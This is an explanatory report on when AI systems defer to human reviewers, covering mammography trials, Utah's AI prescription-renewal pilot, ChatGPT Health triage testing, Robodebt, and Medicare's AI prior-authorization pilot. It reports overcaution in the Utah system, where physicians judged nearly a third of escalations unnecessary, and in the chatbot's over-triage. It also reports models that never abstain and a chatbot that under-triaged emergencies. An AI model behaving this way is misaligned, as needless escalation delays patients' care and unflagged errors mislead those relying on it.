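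In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine language models mark answers to 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards. Each rater could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on no more than about 0.5% of answers overall, and two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained in 19,000 judgments each.

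Those two were also the best markers. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus on 87.8% of answers. The average physician agreed with the consensus of the other nine on 88.3%. So a model that never abstains can mark about as well as a physician, and Gemini 3 Flash might have done worse if it had abstained often. But about one in eight of its marks disagreed with the consensus, and it flagged none of them for a physician to check.

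A high abstention rate did not indicate good judgment either. The two smallest models abstained most, on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers, and were the least accurate. One of them, Qwen3-4B, abstained less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest. Physicians' abstention rates also varied widely, from 7% to 41% among the middle half of physicians on the hardest questions. This suggests personal habits like those of the firearms examiners who never eliminated a gun.

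The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. The researchers told the models they had medical expertise, then asked them to abstain only if they lacked it. They also used low reasoning settings and left out the largest models. Philipp and colleagues say that abstention rates alone can't show whether a system abstains on the right cases. That requires comparing its error rate on the cases it answered with the error rate it would have had on the cases it declined.

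### Legal research tools

Lawyers use AI tools that search a database of cases and statutes before answering. This should reduce invented citations, but a tool can still find the wrong case or misdescribe the right one. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers, and counted false answers separately from incomplete ones. The tools differed in how often they gave each. The products have changed since, so the test is now more useful as a model for scoring such tools than as a buying guide.

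Suppose one tool answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to the other 20. Another answers 60 correctly, gives five false answers and leaves 35 unanswered. An ordinary test counts only correct answers, so the first tool scores higher, 80 to 60. With a confidence target of 50%, a false answer loses one point, and the first tool still scores higher, 60 to 55. With a target of 75%, a false answer loses three points, and the second tool scores higher, 45 to 20.

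The choice between them depends on whether the lawyer checks the answer. A lawyer who looks up every citation loses only a few minutes to a false answer and may prefer the first tool. The second is safer for a lawyer who might file the answer unchecked, because a missing answer is easier to notice than a false one.

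## What happened when clinical AI systems deferred

The evidence on clinical AI is strongest where the software decides the least. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a radiologist still read every mammogram. In Utah, when software began recommending repeat prescriptions, a physician had to approve each one. Chatbots that tell people how soon to see a doctor have no such check, and researchers tested one on written cases instead of patients.

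### One radiologist or two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), although nearly all the women are healthy. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need two readers. The software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of them, and two read the highest-risk group. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

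*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to screening by two radiologists without AI. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These are the closest thing to a count of false negatives, although some tumours may have grown after the mammogram.

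| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to a breast radiologist in Barcelona quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). If every mammogram was read either once or twice, about 88% of those in the AI group were read only once.

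The trial doesn't establish the 12% reduction in interval cancers that the same article credits to AI. The margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result narrowly passed. The trial does show that radiologists can do just over half the usual reading without missing many more cancers.

The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The trial's rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Given the reported sensitivities, screening must have found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other 65 or so may have been tumours that the next screening round would have caught, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Some may have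 been harmless, as many prostate cancers are.

Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, the kind doctors most often suspect are harmless. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48). But the researchers report these counts only as description, and two years is too short to learn whether fewer women will die.

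A radiologist read every image and the software determined only whether a second person would look, so none of this tests AI that decides alone. Judging whether the single reader was also necessary would require knowing how many cancers that reader caught in the mammograms with the lowest scores, because an unsupervised system would have missed those. The trial also tested the scores and the help with spotting suspicious areas together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

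The Barcelona radiologist adds that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. Their experience may matter a lot because most images had only one reader, with no colleague to catch mistakes. A clinic that gave single readings to newly trained staff might do worse.

### Letting software settle the clear cases

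A bolder design takes the radiologist out of the easy cases. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this with past mammograms from the German screening programme. Their software uses two cut-offs. It records exams that score below the lower one as normal and treats those above the upper one as suspicious, with a warning in case the radiologist misses them. A radiologist decides the exams in between without seeing the software's assessment.

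The researchers set both edges of the deferral band using one group of exams, looking for the pair that would find the most cancers without adding false alarms. They then tested the system on exams from two screening sites that were not involved in its development. These exams included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal results.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
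| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Software when confident, otherwise the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The software alone did worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the two together did better than either alone because the radiologist read the exams that the software was unsure about. At this setting, the software could have correctly cleared 63% of exams without anyone reading them.

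These percentages aren't comparable with the Swedish ones. They are based on a single reader's opinion before the meeting at which German radiologists settle doubtful cases. They also leave out interval cancers, because the data included only cancers that screening had found. Leaving them out probably didn't give the software an advantage, because the radiologists had missed those cancers too. But we can't tell from the study whether the system would reduce interval cancers, the outcome that mattered most in the Swedish trial.

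In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described CoDoC, a system that learns when an existing AI model should defer to a clinician. They tested it on cases that clinicians had already decided.

A simulation on past data can't show how people would behave with the system in use. Leibig and colleagues assumed that the radiologist's recorded opinion of each exam would have been the same under the new system. But if software removes 63% of exams, nearly all of them normal, cancer becomes about 2.7 times as common in those that remain. That might make a radiologist more alert, or it might tire her because she has no easy images left. The simulation also assumed that she would accept every warning. If she dismissed a third of the correct ones, she would miss some of the extra cancers that the simulation counted as detected.

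Old records also can't show what happens after a clinic buys a new machine. The researchers excluded the 12% of exams that came from less common makes of scanner. Vara, the Berlin company behind the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers, although the others controlled the data and decided whether to publish. A prospective trial would resolve most of these doubts. The Swedish trial measured how radiologists behave when they work with AI, but its system was allowed to do much less on its own.

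### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI handles repeat prescriptions. A patient who already takes a drug for a long-term condition can use the system to request another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. The patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. The system then either recommends the renewal or escalates the request to a physician.

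The system covers about 190 common drugs. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug such as a strong painkiller. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), it must escalate any case that is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time.

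The state planned three phases. In Phase 1, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase 2, a physician reviews the prescription soon after the system issues it. In Phase 3, physicians check only a random sample.

Results from the first five months appeared in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, some of them because the patient needed new laboratory tests. The table shows the reviewing physicians' opinions per 1,000 requests.

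| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician approved | 655 |
| | First wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

These reviews produced two accurate agreement figures. The first physician approved 91% of the recommended renewals (655 of 720). In the other 9%, that physician wanted something more, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Counting approvals by either physician, agreement was 97% (698 of 720).

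The 97% could hardly have been lower than the 91%, because the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved. If an equally strict second physician had also reviewed the 655 approvals, they would have questioned about 43 of them, and both physicians would have approved only 85% of the recommended renewals. So the same reviews could support approval rates of 85%, 91% or 97%, much as one study of cartridge cases could support several error rates. On the same assumption, the two physicians would have agreed with each other in about 88% of cases. This fits the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

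Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and that the sample was small. Doctronic hopes to need fewer of these physicians, which could have made them more lenient, though they did question one renewal in eleven. According to the state's slides, an independent evaluation has begun, and someone outside the company will validate its data.

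A less obvious weakness is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a fainting spell, the physician reading its summary would probably not learn of it. Both would then approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. A stronger test would have some patients speak to a physician who had not seen the AI's summary, and then compare that physician's decision with the AI's.

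### Too cautious, or not cautious enough?

The physicians considered nearly a third of the escalations unnecessary. Each of these over-referrals led to a phone or video appointment with a clinician, according to the state's data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). That is a nuisance for most patients, but someone with only a few tablets left may run out before the appointment. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state called this overcaution welcome in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

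One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. It should do so carefully, because with a looser cut-off the system would approve requests from some of the 87 patients who did not need a physician, but also from some of the 193 who did. The right cut-off depends on how well the system can tell the two groups apart, which the published percentages don't show. If the 87 are mostly patients on low-risk drugs who gave one odd answer, the company could safely approve many of their requests. If they look just like the 193, it can't approve their requests without taking more risk.

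The state has also made some escalations depend on fixed rules instead of the software's judgment. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which supervises the pilot, proposed that the system ask anyone renewing certain blood thinners about bruising, bleeding, signs of a stroke-like bleed in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. A single yes would send the request to a physician. The office also proposed taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the list. Like England's 3% threshold for cancer referrals, such rules can trigger a referral even when the doctor or software applying them registers no uncertainty.

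According to the memo, Doctronic works from a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed, which leaves out blood tests, blood pressure readings, hospital notes and new diagnoses. For example, a patient taking an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which could make the drug dangerous, and may not mention the diagnosis. The office admits that the missing records matter most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

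Its defence is that ordinary practice is often no better. In many clinics, a doctor who has never met the patient works through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah already lets pharmacists supply up to 30 days of some drugs in an emergency without asking a doctor. The comparison is fair, because a new system should be judged against the care people actually get, but a pharmacist at least talks to the customer and may know her, as the memo acknowledges. The office decided not to require access to full records, partly because about a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular doctor. Instead, it recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and note why any refuse.

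### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

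The state refused the next day. It said that physicians and other specialists had vetted the system before launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. It added that the board is only advisory and should have approved its letter at a public meeting. Relations seem to have improved since, and the state and the board have set up a joint working group.

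The state's answer deals with Phase 1, but much of the concern is about what comes after it. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, argued in a letter of 25 June that agreement rates don't by themselves show that a system is safe to use alone. It said the renewals physicians had questioned were a reason to keep physicians involved, and it urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe.

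This argument has some force. Of every 1,000 requests, between 22 and 65 would be renewals that at least one physician was unwilling to approve immediately. In Phase 1, there is a further check before the patient receives the drug. In Phase 2, the patient may already have the drug before any review. The state's letter describes a review of prescriptions soon after the system issues them, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in that phase. A 10% sample would include between two and seven of those renewals. The company can use sampling to detect that its system is getting worse, but sampling does little for most of the patients affected.

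Accounts of when the review will loosen also differ. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians will review the first 250 patients as they come in and the next 1,000 afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class are reviewed, which is a much stricter test. Either review could miss rare harms. Even if physicians checked 1,250 renewals and found no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as about 1 in 400.

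Utah has set explicit thresholds for another company, Legion Health. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions, and then with more than 99% of the next 1,000, before review drops to a monthly sample. Both of Doctronic's early figures, 91% and 97%, would fall short of those thresholds, though the two companies may not count agreement the same way.

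About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in any case where its physicians and software disagreed. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most of those measurements until later phases.

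The pilot was still in Phase 1 after seven months, but Utah has widened the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's.

The pilot also shows how responsibility can be lost during a handover. In its terms of service, Doctronic said that it could not be liable for malpractice and that using the service created no doctor–patient relationship. In its memo, the state proposed deleting both statements for renewals and lifting a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. The argument for these changes is that a harmed patient has nobody to hold to account if no physician reviews a renewal in advance and the company disclaims responsibility.

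### ChatGPT Health and the emergency room

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Users get its advice without a clinician involved, so when it refers someone to a doctor, that person has to act on the referral. Its advice can be too relaxed (under-triage) or too urgent (over-triage).

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot within days of its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each version 16 times, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one of four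 recommendations, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Half the cases had a single right answer.

| Right advice | Written cases | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48% |

The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It did refer these patients, but with far too little urgency. Waiting that long is dangerous for someone who is struggling to breathe, and the patient might not question the advice because it sounds responsible.

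The 52% figure comes from only two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The asthma patient had used his inhaler four times without relief, and in one version his blood tests suggested that his breathing was starting to fail. The chatbot's explanation mentioned this warning sign but played it down, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

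The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and the chatbot got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the main test would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither shows how often the chatbot under-triages emergencies in general. The results suggest that it can recognise a well-known emergency but may miss one that is still developing.

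At the other end of the scale, the chatbot over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses (65%), usually by one level, and sent none of these patients to the emergency department. The over-triage rate was 95% when the case gave only symptoms and 34% when it included test results. One patient had a mild sore throat, and without a test for a bacterial infection, the chatbot usually advised him to see a doctor within two days. This is over-referral by the study's standard, but most people at home have no test results, and a cautious doctor on the phone might give the same advice. Test results didn't help in the emergencies, where the under-triage rate was 56% with them and 47% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

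When two adjacent levels of urgency were both reasonable, a reassuring or alarming comment from a friend or relative could change the answer. The answer changed in 13% of responses with such a comment, compared with 3% without one. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, a bare majority that the paper's summary describes as "most", and nearly all the new answers were still medically acceptable. The study found no clear effect of race or sex, but it was too small to rule one out.

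The banner that gives users the number of a suicide crisis line also appeared inconsistently. For a 27-year-old man with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the prompt added normal blood test results, which are no reason to think him any safer. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 versions of seven such cases. It was more reliable for a patient who had not thought about how he might harm himself than for patients who had. This inconsistency is more worrying than the one involving sore throats, because showing a phone number has almost no downside and leaving it out could lead to a death.

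### How far to trust the test

The forced choice between four levels may have made the chatbot look worse than it is. In ordinary use, it might tell the asthma patient to call his doctor today but go to hospital if he gets worse, which is a form of safety-netting. The researchers acknowledge that their format didn't allow such advice. Each prompt also contained everything the patient had to say, so the test didn't measure whether the chatbot asks good questions.

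Real users could do worse, however, because they leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice. The researchers therefore think their test, if anything, overestimated real-world performance.

The answer key is another possible weakness. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, describes the three physicians who set the right answers as independent. They worked separately and agreed closely, but all three co-wrote the paper. This probably matters little for the emergencies, because the key follows published guidelines. It could matter more for cases on the line between staying at home and seeing a doctor within weeks, where a different panel might have been more cautious.

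The test also covered one product over three days in January 2026, when it ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers plan to test later versions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* provides some evidence on newer models, using questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk cases in 4 of 50 responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5 over-triaged in only about 5% of all its responses.

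An 8% rate is far better than 52%, and breathing problems were where ChatGPT Health had done worst. But the cases and the product were both different, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from a better model. Four patients in 50 is still a lot when the advice is about whether to get urgent help.

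## Making human review more than a formality

In Utah's prescription pilot, a physician approves each renewal, but works from a summary the software prepared. The value of such a check depends on which decisions go to a person, who that person is, what they see, how much time they have and whether they can overturn the software's decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded welfare repayments from people who often owed nothing, failed on nearly all of these points.

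### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records show only their annual income. The Department of Human Services used the annual figures to look for overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by an Australian financial regulator. If the two sets of figures didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the department spread the annual income evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

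Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. Her annual income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. Based on that average, she should have received $175 less each fortnight, so after 13 fortnights on the benefit she seems to owe $2,275, even though she owes nothing.

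In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, explains that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had warned about this in 2017, when he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

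Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between the two figures as a reason to investigate and could ask the employer for payslips. After the department automated the scheme in 2016, software calculated debts without an official checking them. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, although in court whoever claims the money normally has to prove it is owed. Some needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. Anyone who had moved house and never saw the letter could end up with a debt because they hadn't replied.

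The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australian Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

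Putting an official at the end of the process would not have been enough to prevent this. If she had seen only the annual income and the averaged figure, she could have checked the division and approved the debt. Somebody needed to find out what the student had earned each fortnight. In the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, calls averaging "without other evidence" patently unreliable.

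### Which decisions go to a person

The X-ray software described earlier refers the cases it is least sure about for human review. That rule would not have caught Robodebt's mistakes, because dividing annual income by 26 produces no confidence score. A system could also choose cases for review by how the decision would affect someone.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes this approach. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

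It isn't always obvious which step is the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. After a woman with a poor score was refused a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score therefore falls under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a bank clerk clicks "refuse" whenever it is low. Without this rule, the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

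The court didn't say how much reliance on a score is too much. One rough measure is how often the lender's decisions differ from those the score alone would have produced, since a clerk who never departs from the score adds nothing.

In a Medicare pilot, the US government chose to require human review only of refusals. Medicare, its health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, has rarely required doctors to get approval before a procedure. The six-year pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need advance approval for more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain. Six technology companies handle the requests with the help of AI.

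*WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, while the companies handling requests should approve them automatically wherever possible. Doctors can also treat the patient without submitting a request first, in which case a clinician at the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

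This makes sense if a wrong refusal is much worse than a wrong approval. It often is, since the patient may be in pain and her own doctor has already recommended the treatment. But CMS chose these procedures partly because they can harm people who don't need them, and its rules allow automatic approvals that no clinician at the company has seen.

Descriptions of the clinician's role also differ. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* reports that when the AI denies a treatment, a clinician must review the denial. But the head of Humata Health, which handles requests in Oklahoma, told the magazine that his company's AI can only approve requests, and a nurse or doctor looks at the rest. A clinician at Humata therefore gets an undecided case rather than a denial to check. Experiments on reviewers suggest that this difference could affect the clinician's decision.

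### Who the reviewer is

According to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A junior employee who needs permission to disagree with the software would fail that test, as would an expert who sees only the score.

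The EU's AI Act has similar rules for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

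These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a week beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit scoring or benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes reclaiming public benefits, but it might not have covered Robodebt, because dividing an income by 26 is probably too simple to count as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

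Even a competent reviewer with full authority may work for an organisation that benefits financially from a particular decision. The clinicians who review Medicare refusals work for the technology companies, and CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that a company earns a share of the savings from each refusal that meets the rules. Jeb Shepard of the Washington State Medical Association told BBC Science Focus, "You're incentivising an entity to deny care." Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews.

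CMS replies that it has removed the incentive to refuse wrongly. It audits decisions and cuts the pay of companies that are inaccurate or slow. A company gets only one payment per patient for each service, bears the cost of repeat requests, and loses its payment if an appeal succeeds.

The last of these protections works only when people appeal. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal but loses the fee if an appeal succeeds, and one wrong refusal in ten is successfully appealed. A wrong refusal still earns the company an average of $90 before costs. Audits would have to catch most of the rest, which they can do only if auditors review enough refusals and judge them independently. Paying the same fee for approvals and refusals would be simpler, but it would give the company less reason to look hard for waste.

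None of this shows that clinicians are refusing treatment for money. CMS's rules describe what the company earns, which may not affect a clinician's salary.

### What the reviewer sees

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle with a painful back condition, needed a steroid injection. His doctors asked for approval three times, adding documents after the first refusal, and Medicare's contractor refused each time. He then learned that AI had been involved. "It's not even another person at the other end?" he recalled thinking.

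Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have reviewed all three refusals. Perhaps one did, but a patient can't tell whether the clinician reviewed the case carefully or just clicked a button. Yasamin Alazawi, who submits requests for a surgery in the same state, told BBC Science Focus that the reasons for refusal usually don't match the doctor's findings, as though nobody had read the documents. In KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, a supervisor at an Oklahoma radiology practice says that reviewers ask for scans already in the file.

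Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, says that missing documents may cause refusals, and that doctors can resubmit a request or discuss it with a Virtix doctor. People with a grievance are also the most likely to speak to reporters. But an auditor could easily settle part of this dispute by checking whether the reviewer opened the file, and for how long.

An AI's prediction may sway even a reviewer who reads the file. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), which used photographs from a wildlife conservation project, Bondi, Koster and colleagues varied whether participants learned that the AI had deferred a case and whether they saw its prediction. People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues explain in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) that the prediction acted as an anchor, pulling people's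 answers towards it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how strong that pull can be for professionals. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories of suspicion and told them that the accompanying suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

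| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The study compares how the radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how they would have done without any. They also knew that their answers wouldn't affect a patient's care, and choosing the exact category is harder than deciding whether a woman needs more tests.

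The effect would be worst on deferred cases, because the machine is most often wrong on those. In the hospital example, the software was right on only 60% of the hardest X-rays. If inexperienced radiologists saw its suggestions and reacted as they did in the experiment, they would be right on 0.6 × 79.7% + 0.4 × 19.8%, or about 56%, which is slightly worse than the software alone. The very experienced group would reach about 68%. The experiment used a different task, so this is only an illustration of how review could make matters worse.

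Qazi and colleagues (2025) later found a similar result with language models in a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Those who saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those whose advice had no errors. Training therefore doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from being misled by wrong advice, though the study was small and used written cases.

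One remedy is to have the reviewer record an opinion before seeing the machine's, then explain any change. This takes longer and wouldn't suit every system. In the Swedish mammography trial, the software pointed out suspicious areas to the radiologists, and they found more cancers. Pointing out a shadow on an image may do less harm than telling the reviewer what it is, but that needs testing for each system.

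### How much time they have

Suppose an agency handles 2,000 cases a day, its software defers 10% of them to human reviewers, and each reviewer can review carefully for five hours a day. At six minutes each, the 200 deferred cases need 20 hours of review, or four reviewers. If the agency tightens the software's cut-off so that it defers 25%, the 500 deferred cases need 50 hours, or ten reviewers.

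If it keeps the original four, they have 2.4 minutes for each case. They could keep taking six minutes, but the queue would grow by 300 cases a day. After 20 working days, 6,000 cases would be waiting, which is 30 days' work even if no new ones arrived. Managers who watch the queue will notice the backlog much sooner than they would notice rushed reviews, because a rushed review looks the same as a proper one in the figures.

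The calculation is also optimistic. Deferred cases are harder than average, so a review time based on ordinary cases will be too short. A team with exactly 20 hours for 20 hours' work has no slack. If 240 cases arrive on Monday, 40 wait until Tuesday, but if only 160 arrive, the team can't use the spare time to start on Tuesday's cases. Workload limits built into a deferral system, like the daily quota in the hospital example, can prevent such backlogs.

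The Medicare contractors were supposed to answer within three days, but they fell behind almost immediately. On 6 February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Later that month, CMS wrote to the Arizona contractor, Zyter, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. Hanson reports that Genzeon took full responsibility, while Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults that it said did not affect clinical review.

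Hospitals in Washington said that standard approvals, which used to take three days, now took 15 to 20, according to a senator's report covered in Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later ordered Virtix to produce a plan for meeting its deadlines.

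By default, the patient goes untreated during these delays. A doctor in New Jersey told KFF Health News that by the time one patient's back procedure was approved, the patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care. Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the government's records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. Her organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which criticises the programme, sued to obtain the records. But Hanson says the letters from CMS don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

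### How deferral changes the reviewer

A system that learns to defer usually relies on how well the expert performed on past cases. But deferral changes which cases she sees, and that can change how well she performs.

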